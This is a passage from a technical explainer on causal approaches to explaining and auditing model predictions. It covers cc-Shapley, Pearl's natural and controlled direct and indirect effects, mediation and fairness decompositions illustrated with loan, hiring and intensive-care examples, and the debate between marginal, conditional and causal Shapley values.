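Glucose has the same score in both rows because nothing in the graph influences carbohydrate intake, so setting intake gives the same result as observing it. Knowing about the breakfast still affects the calculation, but its effect is counted in the score for glucose. Unlike the ordinary scores, the cc-Shapley scores don't add up to the difference between this patient's probability and the average, and Martin and Haufe acknowledge that they generally won't. For this patient their total is positive, which doesn't explain why the probability is so low.

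Martin and Haufe tested the method on 3,000 randomly generated linear systems, each with eight features. They measured how one feature's regression coefficient changed when they accounted for a second feature. Where the second feature acted mainly as a collider, observing it usually changed the coefficient greatly, while setting it left the coefficient unchanged. In a separate simulation, a high body mass index (BMI) raised the risk of diabetes, and both BMI and diabetes affected two blood-sugar measurements. With ordinary Shapley values, a high BMI counted as evidence against diabetes, and cc-Shapley restored the expected sign.

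Martin and Haufe also used real data on eight proteins, predicting the level of one from the others. The protein PKC, by itself, had a slight positive association with the target. Its ordinary Shapley values were mixed or negative, while its cc-Shapley values stayed slightly positive. This is weaker evidence than the simulations because nobody knows the correct scores. They also argue that single-feature associations are not enough to judge a feature's importance, so agreement with such an association is only a rough check.

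The method needs a causal graph and assumes that the graph includes every confounder. It also takes a lot of computation, because with eight features, each feature has 128 possible sets of other features, and each set requires two fitted models.

### What it means for a model to use a feature

One can also argue that the negative score for carbohydrates was correct. The cc-Shapley formula describes how features relate to the outcome, not how any particular trained model uses them. A model that has learned the best prediction lowers the probability of diabetes when the carbohydrate value is higher, and an explanation of that model should reflect that. If a nurse entered 110 instead of 60 for carbohydrates for a patient with a reading of 135, the predicted probability would fall to almost zero. A developer who deleted the carbohydrate field because cc-Shapley scored it zero would make the model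 less accurate.

Haufe and colleagues accept that most scoring methods try to identify the features a model uses, but they question what "using" a feature means. In one of their examples, the first feature equals the outcome minus the second feature, and the second is unrelated to the outcome. A model that adds the two features recovers the outcome perfectly. It gives both features equal weight, but its output is statistically independent of the second feature.

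Much of this disagreement comes from the difference between changing an entry and changing the thing it records. In that example, overwriting the second feature changes the output, but changing the real quantity does not, because the first feature then moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. Similarly, if the patient had really eaten 110 units of carbohydrate instead of 60, the glucose reading would have been 155 instead of 135, and the predicted probability would be the same. The model lowers the predicted probability of diabetes for a higher carbohydrate entry to cancel the effect of a larger breakfast on the glucose reading.

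The same ambiguity matters when an auditor finds that a hiring model gives weight to an applicant's sex. According to Haufe and colleagues, the model may be using sex as information about future performance, or to remove a sex-related difference from another feature. The weight is non-zero in both cases, so the auditor needs to know how the features came to be related to tell which it is.

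## Separating direct from indirect effects

In the loan example, giving every applicant one more unit of education raises the average score by 2. Because the model is linear, an analyst can split this effect by multiplying the coefficients along each path. Education's direct effect on the score is 1, and its indirect effect, through income, is 0.5 × 2 = 1. Most machine-learning models are not linear, so analysts need definitions of direct and indirect effects that do not rely on coefficients.

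Direct and indirect effects can be more useful to know than the total effect. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (first published in 2001), borrows the example of a contraceptive pill suspected of causing blood clots. The pill also prevents pregnancies, which themselves cause clots, so its total effect depends on how many of its users would otherwise become pregnant. That varies with marital status and other circumstances, but the direct effect is a biological relationship that should be similar everywhere.

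### Controlled and natural effects

Suppose education rises from a starting level e* to a new level e. Let I_e be the income that an applicant would have with education e. Pearl's definitions, applied to the loan model, are:

```
total effect               = average of  f(e, I_e)  − f(e*, I_e*)
controlled direct effect   = average of  f(e, i)    − f(e*, i)      for a chosen income i
natural direct effect      = average of  f(e, I_e*) − f(e*, I_e*)
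natural indirect effect    = average of  f(e*, I_e) − f(e*, I_e*)
```

The controlled direct effect is the change in the prediction when education goes from e* to e and everyone's income is fixed at the same value. For the natural direct effect, each applicant's income is instead fixed at what it would have been with education e*. For the natural indirect effect, the education input stays at e* while income changes to what it would have been with education e.

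Pearl illustrates the difference between controlled and natural direct effects with a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and aspirin may change how well the drug works. A patient might take aspirin only when on the drug, and the drug might work for that patient only in combination with aspirin. If aspirin is fixed at an ordinary dose, the drug cures this patient, so it has a controlled direct effect. Its natural direct effect is zero, because this patient takes no aspirin when off the drug.

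A doctor deciding whether to recommend aspirin alongside a drug that causes headaches needs to know the drug's controlled direct effect both with aspirin and without it. If the manufacturer hopes to remove the headaches, it needs the natural direct effect instead, because patients would go back to their usual aspirin use, which varies from person to person.

There is no controlled indirect effect, because holding a mediator fixed cannot switch off the direct path. We would measure the natural indirect effect by withholding the drug and giving each patient as much aspirin as they would have taken while on the drug.

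Pearl also applies the definitions to sex discrimination in hiring. The natural direct effect is the change in men's hiring rate if employers treated men's applications as though they came from women. The natural indirect effect is the change in that rate if men had women's qualifications. This indirect effect is the predicted hiring gap that would remain if employers could no longer find out an applicant's sex.

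According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), the epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland introduced the definition of the natural direct effect in 1992. They called it the "pure" direct effect, and Pearl later renamed it.

### When the paths interact

In the original loan model, the controlled and natural direct effects are both 1, and the direct and indirect effects add up to the total. This changes if education counts for more when income is high:

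```
f = E + 2I + E·I
```

Suppose education rises from 0 to 1 for everyone. Average income then rises from 0 to 0.5. The average score depends on which of the two changes reach the model:

| Education entry | Income | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | as it would be with E = 0 | 0 |
| 1 | as it would be with E = 0 | 1 |
| 0 | as it would be with E = 1 | 1 |
| 1 | as it would be with E = 1 | 2.5 |

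The natural direct and indirect effects are each 1, but the total effect is 2.5. The other 0.5 arises only when both changes happen together, since it is the extra unit of education multiplied by the extra half unit of income.

The controlled direct effect depends on the chosen income, i. It equals 1 + i, so it is 1 when everyone has an income of 0 and 3 when everyone has an income of 2. A single number for "the effect of education with income held fixed" would be meaningless without stating the income.

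Pearl proved two exact formulas for the total, both of which use the effect of moving in the opposite direction, from e back to e*:

```
total = natural direct (e* to e)   − natural indirect (e to e*)  =  1 − (−1.5)
total = natural indirect (e* to e) − natural direct (e to e*)    =  1 − (−1.5)
```

The top formula counts the leftover 0.5 as indirect, which gives 1 direct and 1.5 indirect. The bottom formula counts it as direct, which gives 1.5 direct and 1 indirect. Robins and Greenland used the term "total indirect effect" for an indirect effect that includes the leftover. An analyst can also report the interaction separately, as 1 + 1 + 0.5, or split it equally, as a Shapley value would.

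The two conventions measure different effects, so data can't show which is right. One gives the rise in the score when only one path is active, 1, and the other gives the fall when both are active and one is then blocked, 1.5. A lender that wants to know how much of the increase would disappear if it held the education entry fixed needs the 1.5.

### The mediation formula

Natural effects describe mixed situations, such as a new education level combined with the old income, which nobody has observed. Under certain assumptions, ordinary records are still enough to calculate their averages. For a cause X that changes from x* to x, a mediator Z and a result Y, Pearl's formulas are:

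```
natural direct effect
  = sum over z of  [average Y given x and z − average Y given x* and z] × P(z | x*)

natural indirect effect
  = sum over z of  (average Y given x* and z) × [P(z | x) − P(z | x*)]
```

The expressions for the direct and indirect effects became known as the mediation formula. The direct effect is an average of controlled direct effects, weighted by how common each value of the mediator is when X is at its starting level. The indirect effect is the change in the outcome when X stays at its starting level and only the distribution of the mediator changes.

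This version requires that X and Z have no common cause. Education and income have one, regional prosperity, which accounts for half of the income difference between applicants with E = 1 and those with E = 0. In the original model, the formula would therefore give an indirect effect of 2 instead of 1. If the lender recorded prosperity, adjusting P(z | x) for it would give the correct answer.

The formula is also valid only if there is no hidden confounding between the mediator and the result. In addition, for every value z, the result a person would have under X = x and Z = z must be independent of the mediator value the same person would have under X = x*, perhaps after adjusting for recorded characteristics. Statisticians call this second condition a cross-world assumption because it relates what would happen to a person under two different treatments.

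An invented example shows why trials cannot check it. Suppose that everyone who takes Pearl's drug gets a headache and takes aspirin, and that half of untreated patients also take aspirin. Nobody recovers without the drug. The drug works only with aspirin in half of the patients, and only without aspirin in the other half.

In town A, the patients who need aspirin for the drug to work are the ones who take it when untreated, while in town B they are the ones who don't. If everyone took the drug but kept their untreated aspirin habits, all of A's patients would recover and none of B's would. But in a trial that assigned both the drug and aspirin at random, the recovery rate among patients on the drug would be 50% in both towns, with or without aspirin. The mediation formula would give a natural direct effect of 50 percentage points for both. To tell the towns apart, researchers would have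 to observe the same patients on and off the drug and assume that nothing else about them had changed in between.

Pearl derives the cross-world assumption from the graph by assuming that the noise terms are independent. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* describes this as a stronger assumption than Robins's framework requires. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) describes an alternative that an experiment could carry out. Researchers would give each patient an aspirin intake drawn at random from those of similar untreated patients, instead of the intake that patient would have had without treatment. In the invented towns, half of the patients would recover under this scheme, and a trial could confirm it. But that result would apply to randomly assigned aspirin, and would be wrong for people who keep their own habits.

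For the loan score, the cross-world assumption holds automatically, because the score depends only on the two entries. The lender still has to know how education affects income. If the question were about repayment instead of the score, the assumption would matter again, because unrecorded traits could influence both an applicant's income and how they respond to more education.

### Effects along chosen paths

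With several mediators, an analyst may want the effect of X along only some paths. Pearl defines this path-specific effect by letting the change in X travel only along the chosen arrows. Every other arrow carries the value it would have had if X had not changed.

For example, suppose that the lender's form also asks for type of job, that education influences the job, and that the job influences income:

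```
education -> job -> income -> score
education -> income
education -> score
job -> score
```

To isolate the path education → job → income → score, the analyst must calculate income from the applicant's new job and old level of education, then calculate the score from that income, the old job and the old level of education. The calculation therefore uses two different jobs for the same applicant.

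This makes the effect impossible to identify in general, even if the records include every common cause. The analyst would need to know which pairs of jobs the same people would have had at the two levels of education, but each person has only one level. The effect can still be identified for particular equations. In a linear model, for example, it is the product of the three coefficients along the path.

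Pearl left open which path-specific effects are identifiable. Chen Avin, Ilya Shpitser and Pearl answered the question in 2005, and *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) restates their condition, the "recanting witness" criterion. An effect is not identifiable when X affects a variable along a chosen path and that variable then affects the result along both a chosen path and an excluded one. The job is such a variable here, so it would need its new value on one path and its old value on the other. If the analyst instead estimates the whole effect that passes through the job, the job needs only its new value and this conflict does not arise.

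The same criterion applies to ordinary direct and indirect effects. Education influences the job, which affects both income and the score. If income is the only mediator of interest, the natural direct effect and the natural indirect effect through income are therefore not identifiable in general. An analyst can avoid this problem by treating job and income as one set of mediators, but then gets only their combined indirect effect.

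### Splitting a gap between groups

Complaints of discrimination usually start from a difference between groups, which can include confounding as well as causal effects. Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, extended the decomposition to cover such differences. Their causal explanation formula splits the difference in average outcome between groups x0 and x1 into direct, indirect and spurious parts, with the spurious part due to common causes.

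The formula can be read as a sequence of four averages:

1. The average result in group x0.
2. The average for the same people if X changed to x1 on the direct path only.
3. The average for the same people if X changed to x1 on all causal paths.
4. The average result in group x1.

The difference between averages 1 and 2 is the direct part, the difference between 2 and 3 is the indirect part, and the difference between 3 and 4 is the spurious part. The three parts add up to the whole gap whatever the equations are, because each difference starts at the average where the previous one ended.

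Applying this to the loan model, with applicants who have E = 0 as group x0 and those who have E = 1 as group x1, gives:

| Model | Average 1 | Average 2 | Average 3 | Average 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f = E + 2I | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| f = E + 2I + E·I | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 4 |

In the original model, the gap of 3 consists of 1 direct, 1 indirect and 1 spurious. In the model with interaction, the gap of 4 consists of 1 direct, 1.5 indirect and 1.5 spurious. Zhang and Bareinboim also give a version that starts from group x1 and works backwards, which divides the same gap of 4 into 2 direct, 1 indirect and 1 spurious. The share of the gap reported as direct discrimination could therefore be a quarter or a half, depending on the version used, even with the same data and graph.

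Zhang and Bareinboim show the need for a spurious part with a fictional company that is accused of religious discrimination but hires people only for their education. In this society, education makes people less religious, and religious people tend to live near places of worship. In the extreme case they simulate, the hiring rates of believers and non-believers differ by 100 percentage points. The total, natural direct and natural indirect effects of religion on hiring are all zero, so they cannot explain the gap. The causal explanation formula attributes the whole gap to education, the common cause of religion and hiring.

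Analysts can estimate direct and indirect effects from recorded data using a simple graph called the standard fairness model. It has a protected attribute X, confounders Z, mediators W and an outcome Y, and it assumes no hidden common causes. If the analyst cannot rule out hidden confounding, the data may still limit each effect to a range of values. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) demonstrates this approach on scores for the risk of reoffending.

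### Deaths in intensive care

Plečko, Secombe and colleagues (2025), in *An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity*, used the decomposition to study deaths after admission to intensive care. Y is a real outcome here rather than a prediction, but the researchers note that a model trained on such records could learn the same disparities. Their Australian data covered 1,035,890 patients at 181 hospitals, 38,736 of them Indigenous. They also studied 38,844 Black and white patients at a Boston hospital, 4,640 of them African-American.

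The confounders were age and sex, plus socioeconomic status in Australia. The mediators were chronic health, the reason for admission and the severity of the illness. The table's figures are in percentage points, and a positive number means a higher death rate in the majority group.

| | Whole gap | Confounded | Indirect | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | −0.4 | +1.8 | −2.7 | +0.5 |
| Boston | +0.8 | +1.1 | −1.3 | +1.0 |

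The overall gap has opposite signs in Australia and Boston, but each of its parts has the same sign in both places. Minority patients were younger, by 13.6 years on average in Australia and 6.3 years in Boston, which lowered their death rate. They also had worse chronic health and more unplanned admissions, which raised it. In Australia, the indirect part was almost seven times as large as the overall gap.

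The direct effect is harder to interpret. It seems to imply that, among otherwise similar patients, belonging to a minority is protective. The researchers doubted a biological explanation, because the two minority groups have very different ancestry and the effect appeared for medical admissions in particular. Better data on social disadvantage would probably have made the effect larger.

One suggested explanation for the apparent protection of minority patients is a difference in who reaches intensive care. Relative to their numbers in the population, Indigenous Australians were 182 percent more likely than others to be admitted for a medical reason and 79 percent more likely for emergency surgery, but 14 percent less likely for planned surgery. If poor access to primary care lets preventable conditions become emergencies, minority patients in intensive care will include more people with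 a good chance of survival. The apparent protection would then result from studying only admitted patients. This explanation is plausible, but the admission rates do not prove it.

In both countries, the researchers also found interactions between the direct and indirect paths, and between the indirect and confounded paths. The 0.5 and 1.0 in the direct column therefore depend partly on the convention for dividing the gap, and they average over patients whose direct effects differ.

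Whether an effect counts as direct also depends on which mediators the graph includes. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) analyses Adult, a widely used American census dataset in which women are about 19 percentage points more likely than men to have a low income. Under the assumed graph, the direct effect of gender accounts for about 16 of those points. That figure includes any influence of gender that passes through mediators missing from the graph, so it does not measure how much employers discriminate.

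### Deciding which paths are unfair

Records alone don't always show which path produced a gap. Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Equality of Opportunity in Classification*, give an artificial case in which race, prior convictions and a demographic variable always have the same value. Three classifiers predict reoffending, one using only race, one using only prior convictions and one using only the demographic variable. All three have the same gap in false positives, which are people wrongly flagged who don't go on to reoffend.

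Reducing a gap without controlling its parts can make direct discrimination worse. In a simulation, Zhang and Bareinboim trained a classifier to halve the gap in false-positive rates, from 0.476 to 0.238. The part due to direct discrimination grew from 0.381 to 0.620, because it was opposite in direction to the overall gap and training increased it to offset the other parts. When they halved each part instead, the overall gap was again 0.238, but the direct part fell to 0.191, and accuracy fell only from 90.4 to 90.1 percent.

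They also used data from COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to estimate the risk of reoffending. They could not identify the direct part with their formulas when a classifier used prior convictions, so they removed that feature. With the remaining features, an unconstrained classifier had a direct part of 6.6 percentage points in size. Constraining only the overall gap reduced this to 1.5 points, and constraining the direct part reduced it to 0.1. The classifier with its direct part constrained was 72.1 percent accurate, compared with 74.6 percent for an unconstrained one that could also use prior convictions.

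Even a perfect decomposition does not determine which parts are unfair. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) discusses graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, where a 1975 study found that men were 14 percent more likely than women to be admitted. Women applied more often to departments that rejected more of their applicants. A university could not lawfully base admission on gender itself, but it might be acceptable for gender to affect admission through the applicant's choice of department. Data can show how much each path contributes, but whether a university may leave the department path in place depends on why women choose those departments, why those departments have fewer places, and what the university owes its applicants.

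Under American law, a practice that harms a protected group can be lawful if it serves a "business necessity". Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, observe that courts decide this case by case. They also object to approving an entire causal path from a protected attribute to a decision. Banks have used neighbourhood to deny loans to particular racial groups, a practice known as redlining. If a regulator allows neighbourhood as a legitimate factor without limiting its weight, a lender can use it to discriminate.

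Training can create this problem without anyone intending it. Grabowicz and colleagues describe loan officers who set interest rates by salary and race and ignore neighbourhood:

```
rate = base − salary − race
```

Race is coded as positive for white applicants, who therefore pay less. Suppose a lender trains a linear model on these decisions without the race column. If salary is unrelated to race, and neighbourhood has a correlation r with race, the best-fitting model is:

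```
rate = base − salary − r × neighbourhood
```

Neighbourhood had no influence on the original decisions, but now substitutes for race. Grabowicz and colleagues propose removing the influence of race while keeping the influence of every other feature at its original level. Neighbourhood would then have a weight of zero. This method assumes that the other features' original weights were acceptable. If the officers had already used neighbourhood as a substitute for race, keeping its influence would preserve the discrimination.

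In *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models*, Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko (2026) use a language model to write profiles of fictional people and let the user specify which causal effects to remove. For example, a user can remove the direct effect of sex on salary but keep its effect through education.

The choice of permitted variables can also affect what an analyst can calculate. Okanović and colleagues prove that the permitted effects can be identified if, for every permitted variable, the user also permits any of its direct causes that sex influences. In their example, permitting education alone meets this condition, but permitting employment without education doesn't, because sex influences education, which influences employment. Identifying the effects might then require stronger assumptions.

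### Building indirect effects into a network

The decompositions so far keep the causal graph outside the model. Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks*, build part of the graph into the network. An ordinary neural network has no connections between its inputs, so changing one input does not change the others. Within the network itself, every effect of an input is therefore direct.

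They add connections between inputs that match arrows in an assumed causal graph. For the loan model, this would mean a small function inside the network that predicts income from education. The network can then recalculate income when someone changes education. In each pass through the data, training has two phases:

1. The added connections stay fixed, and the rest of the network learns to predict the outcome from the recorded inputs.
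2. The network replaces every input that has a cause among the other inputs with a value calculated from those causes. It then adjusts all its connections, with a penalty for differences between the calculated and recorded values.

Reddy and colleagues measure effects using the same mixed situations as Pearl. For the direct effect, they change an input but hold the inputs it influences at their starting values. For the indirect effect, they hold the input at its starting value and change the inputs it influences. Calculating the averages exactly is slow when there are many inputs, so they use the network's slopes and curvature to approximate it near the average input.

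The table shows the average error across features when the network's total effects are compared with the true effects in the data. It also shows the error for the best of four other methods.

| Data | Reddy and colleagues | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial data with known equations | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Fuel economy of cars | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Lung disease | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Protein signals in cells | 0.22 | 0.32 |

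In the artificial data, removing the added connections raised the error from 0.06 to 0.08, so the connections explain the improvement there. In the lung data, the difference between methods is much smaller than the variation between training runs, which was 0.33. For the cars, the researchers drew the graph themselves and asked the language model GPT-3.5 to check each arrow. They used that graph to build the network and to calculate the "true" effects, so this test could not reveal a mistake in the graph.

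These results are all for total effects. Reddy and colleagues could check indirect effects separately only in the artificial data, where they knew the equations. Their method's average error there was 1.67, compared with 1.72 for causal Shapley values, which did slightly better on another measure of error. One feature in that data influences the outcome only indirectly, so its indirect effect should equal its total effect. Yet its error was 0.04 for the total effect and 3.09 for the indirect effect. Either the two tests used different scales, or errors in the direct and indirect parts cancelled out in the total. In both cases, a good match on total effects doesn't show that the network has divided them correctly into direct and indirect effects.

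The method also assumes that the variables in the graph have no hidden common causes. The loan data violate this assumption, so a network that used the lender's records to learn the link from education to income would make the same error as the mediation formula. With the original scoring formula, it would give an indirect effect of 2 instead of 1.

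## Dividing one prediction among features that influence each other

The applicant with E = 1 and I = 2 scores 5, and the average score is 0. The applicant may want to know how many of those 5 points come from education and how many from income. In the formula f = E + 2I, education adds 1 point and income adds 4. But part of the income may be due to education, and it isn't obvious which of the two should get credit for that part.

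The effects of individual features may not add up to the prediction, so measuring them does not settle how to divide it. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts heart attacks from body mass index and hours of sleep. On average, a body mass index 5 units higher adds 5 percentage points to the risk, and 2 hours less sleep adds 4. For one person who differs from the baseline in both ways, the prediction could be 11 points higher because the two features reinforce each other. A method that divides the prediction has to assign the 2 extra points as well.

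### The Shapley value

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. For a machine-learning model, the members are the features, and the amount to divide is the difference between this prediction and the average one. As in cc-Shapley, a feature's share is the average change when it is revealed, taken over all possible orders. What changes is v(S), the value function, which is the expected prediction when only the features in S are known. Education and income can come in only two orders, so education's share is:

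```
share of education = ½ × [v(education) − v(nothing)] + ½ × [v(both) − v(income)]
```

This rule is the only one with four properties, which Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, list:

- the shares add up to the amount being divided;
- a feature that never changes v gets nothing;
- two features that always change v by the same amount get equal shares;
- if v is a weighted sum of two value functions, the shares are the same weighted sum.

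None of these properties determines v itself. The loan formula needs an income before it can produce a score, so an analyst who has revealed only the education has to fill in the income somehow. There are three common ways to do it:

```
marginal:     v(S) = average of f when the features in S have this applicant's values
                     and the rest come from all applicants
conditional:  v(S) = average of f among applicants who share this applicant's values in S
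causal:       v(S) = average of f under do(S = this applicant's values)
```

If the features were independent and had no influence on each other, all three would give the same answer.

### Five answers for one applicant

For the applicant with a score of 5, the value functions are:

| Revealed | Marginal | Conditional | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Education only | 1 | 3 | 2 |
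| Income only | 4 | 5.14 | 4 |
| Both | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In the marginal column, a missing feature stays at its overall average of 0. Education then adds 1 and income adds 4 in either order, so their shares are 1 and 4.

In the conditional column, the known feature is a clue to the missing one. Applicants with E = 1 score 3 on average. In the other direction, the covariance of education and income is 2 and the variance of income is 3.5, so applicants with I = 2 have an average education of 2 × 2/3.5, or about 1.14. Their average score is 1.14 + 4 = 5.14. The shares are:

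```
education = ½ × (3 − 0)    + ½ × (5 − 5.14) = 1.43
income    = ½ × (5.14 − 0) + ½ × (5 − 3)    = 3.57
```

Learning this applicant's education after their income lowers the expected score slightly, because they have a little less education than is usual at that income.

For the causal column, setting everyone's education to 1 gives an average score of 2. Setting everyone's income to 2 doesn't change their education, so the average score is 4. The shares are:

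```
education = ½ × (2 − 0) + ½ × (5 − 4) = 1.5
income    = ½ × (4 − 0) + ½ × (5 − 2) = 3.5
```

In 2019, Christopher Frye, Ilya Feige and Colin Rowat proposed a further change, asymmetric Shapley values, which use only the orders in which causes come before their effects. In the loan model, that leaves one order, with education first. They combined this restriction with the conditional value function, but it also works with the causal one.

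| Version | Education | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1 | 4 |
| Conditional | 1.43 | 3.57 |
| Causal | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Asymmetric causal | 2 | 3 |
| Asymmetric conditional | 3 | 2 |

All five pairs describe the same applicant and formula, and each adds up to 5. Education's share is three times as large in the last row as in the first, and it exceeds income's share only in the last row.

### The argument for marginal values

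Much of the dispute goes back to SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. They defined their scores with the conditional value function, but it was hard to compute, so they assumed features were independent and approximated it with marginal averages. Other researchers then worked on better approximations of the conditional function. Janzing and colleagues argued that this was a mistake because the marginal averages had been the right quantity from the start.

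Suppose a model has two features that always share the same value, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and its output is the first feature. When both are 1, the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is ½, so the features divide a difference of ½. Conditional Shapley values give each feature ¼, because whichever feature is added first determines the prediction, and credit is averaged over both orders. Half of the credit therefore goes to a feature that the model ignores. Marginal Shapley values give ½ to the first feature and nothing to the second.

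On this view, marginal values are already causal because the system under study is the algorithm, and changing one entry on a form leaves the other entries unchanged.

Janzing and colleagues also ran simulations with linear models. They defined a feature's correct score as its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and its average. Marginal scores came much closer to this than conditional ones, on both artificial data and smartphone sensor measurements. For a linear model, however, the score they defined as correct is the marginal Shapley value, so these tests could hardly have favoured conditional scores.

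*Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2020) gives a stronger example. They trained a model to predict survival from a nutrition survey of 9,932 people and explained its prediction for a 40-year-old relative to a 35-year-old. The marginal score for age was 0.1, meaning a higher risk of death, but the conditional score was −0.26, as though being older were protective. In some orders, the conditional method revealed the person's blood magnesium level before their age. People with that level were on average older than 40, so revealing the real age lowered the predicted risk.

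*Local Additive Feature Attribution* summarises an objection to marginal values from Kjersti Aas, Martin Jullum and Anders Løland: filling in features independently tests the model on combinations that never occur, and can give implausibly large scores to highly correlated features. Frye and others proposed a compromise that fills in only realistic combinations.

The names of the value functions make the literature harder to follow. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) calls the "interventional" value function the most common one and gives the formula for the marginal version. This usage follows from the argument of Janzing and colleagues, but a reader could easily think the scores account for education's influence on income. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends that authors always state which value function they computed.

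### The argument for causal values

Heskes and colleagues accept the reasoning about entries in a form, but they want a score to reflect the causal relations among the real features, so that a root cause gets some credit for its effects through other features. Marginal values cannot do this, because filling in the missing features from the whole population removes every indirect effect.

Their method splits each step into two parts. The direct part is the change in the expected prediction when the feature takes its value but the unrevealed features keep the distribution they had before. The indirect part is the further change when the unrevealed features respond. For the applicant's education:

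| Order | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
| Education first | 1 | 1 |
| Income first | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 0.5 |

When income comes first, it is already fixed by the time education changes, so education cannot affect the prediction through income. Income's share is entirely direct. It is 4 if income comes first. If income comes second, its share is 3, because education has already raised the expected income from 0 to 0.5.

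The indirect part of education's share is therefore 0.5, although one more unit of education raises the average score by 1 through income. Income gets the other 0.5. As a result, education's share of 1.5 is a quarter less than its total effect of 2. Wang and colleagues object to this property of causal Shapley values, since a cause can lose credit merely because the list of features includes its effects.

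#### Two days of bicycle rentals

Heskes and colleagues tested the method on bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., from 2011 and 2012. They trained a model on the date, the season and four weather measurements, then compared two days. On 10 October 2012 the temperature was 13 degrees Celsius and the model predicted 6,117 rentals. On 3 December it was 13.27 degrees and the model predicted 6,241.

The marginal scores for season and temperature were almost the same on both days and gave most of the credit to temperature, even though 13 degrees is cold for early October in Washington and warm for December. The asymmetric scores gave most of the credit to season. The causal scores gave credit to both and differed between the two days. Heskes and colleagues consider the causal scores the most natural explanation.

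They base this preference on psychological research which found that people explain an event by comparing it with what would be normal in the circumstances. They did not ask users which explanation was more helpful, and they acknowledge that such studies are still needed. The marginal scores can also be defended on the grounds that if the model relies mainly on temperature, two days with the same temperature should have similar explanations.

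#### When only part of the graph is known

A full causal graph is a lot to ask for, so Heskes and colleagues use chain graphs, which need only a partial order. The analyst sorts the features into groups and draws arrows between groups. In the bicycle data, the long-term trend came first, then the season, then the weather. Within each group, the analyst states why the features are related:

- If they have a common cause, setting one leaves the others unchanged.
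- If they influence each other, setting one changes the others in the same way as observing it would.

With this information, the method can calculate every causal value function from ordinary records. Two of the older versions are special cases. When all the features are in one group, the method gives marginal values if they share a common cause and conditional values if they influence each other.

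This approach cannot always produce the correct causal shares. In the loan records, those are 1.5 for education and 3.5 for income, but no chain graph of these two features produces them, because education influences income and the two also have a common cause. If the lender puts both features in one group, the shares are 1 and 4 or 1.43 and 3.57, depending on how the lender explains the relation between them. If the lender puts education in an earlier group than income, the method treats the whole relation as the effect of education, and the shares are 2 and 3.

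#### The objection to asymmetric values

Restricting the orders has a drawback, which Heskes and colleagues show with the XOR function, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. If the inputs are independent and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the average output is ½. Learning the first input leaves the expected output at ½, and learning the second determines the output. When the output is 1, each input gets ¼, because each comes second in half of the orders.

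Suppose an analyst adds an arrow of strength zero from the first input to the second. The data and the model stay the same, but asymmetric values now allow only one order, so the shares change from ¼ and ¼ to 0 and ½. The ordinary causal values stay at ¼ each. An analyst who is unsure whether a weak influence exists would therefore do better to avoid the asymmetric version.

Heskes and colleagues do not rule out the asymmetric approach altogether. When events follow a clear sequence in time, people tend to credit or blame the root cause, and the asymmetric values also attribute the effect to that cause. In the loan model, they assign education its full effect of 2 points instead of splitting part of it with income.

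### Choosing the question first

Suppose the lender dropped education from its formula, so that f = 2I. The marginal share of education would fall to 0, but its causal share would still be 0.5, because education raises income. An auditor checking whether the formula uses education needs the marginal share, but that share would mislead someone studying how education affects people's access to credit.

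Conditional values measure a third quantity, how much learning a fact about the applicant changes the best guess of the score. They are useful to someone who has to predict the model's output from an incomplete application. They are a poor guide to either the formula or the effect of more education, because applicants with more education also tend to come from more prosperous regions.

*Null importance* (2026) points out that a score of zero means something different in each version. If intervening on a feature never changes the expected prediction, whichever other features have already been set, its causal Shapley value is zero. The value can also be zero when intervening on the feature raises the expected prediction in some orders and lowers it by the same amount in others.

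There are questions none of these versions can answer. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank that rejects every woman and checks credit scores only for men. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and is rejected. The bank never checked her credit, so her gender alone seems to be the reason.

For example, suppose that half of the applicants are men, half have good credit, and gender and credit are unrelated. A quarter of applicants then get a loan. Learning first either that Alice is a woman or that her credit is bad reduces her chance from ¼ to 0, and then learning the other fact changes nothing, so each feature gets −⅛. Causal values give the same result because gender and credit do not influence each other in this example.

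The even split follows from the function that maps gender and credit to the bank's decision. A bank that checked credit first and gender second would approve exactly the same people, so any score based only on that function would be the same for both banks. Explaining what happened to Alice requires including the credit check itself as a variable. Urbaniak and colleagues propose a score computed by changing Alice's gender while holding fixed the fact that she never failed a credit check. This score ranks gender above credit, but without holding such facts fixed, the ranking reverses. Computing it also requires a complete causal model that can simulate individual cases, which is far more than a Shapley value based on the function requires.

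### Estimating thousands of interventions

Causal Shapley values explain the output of a model. In 2022, Yonghan Jung and colleagues proposed do-Shapley values, or do-SHAP, which apply the same idea to a real outcome Y:

```
v(S) = average of Y under do(S = s)
```

The difficulty is the number of interventions. Ten features have 1,024 possible subsets, and twenty have more than a million. In the original method, an analyst had to derive a separate formula for each subset, train models to estimate its terms, and combine the results.

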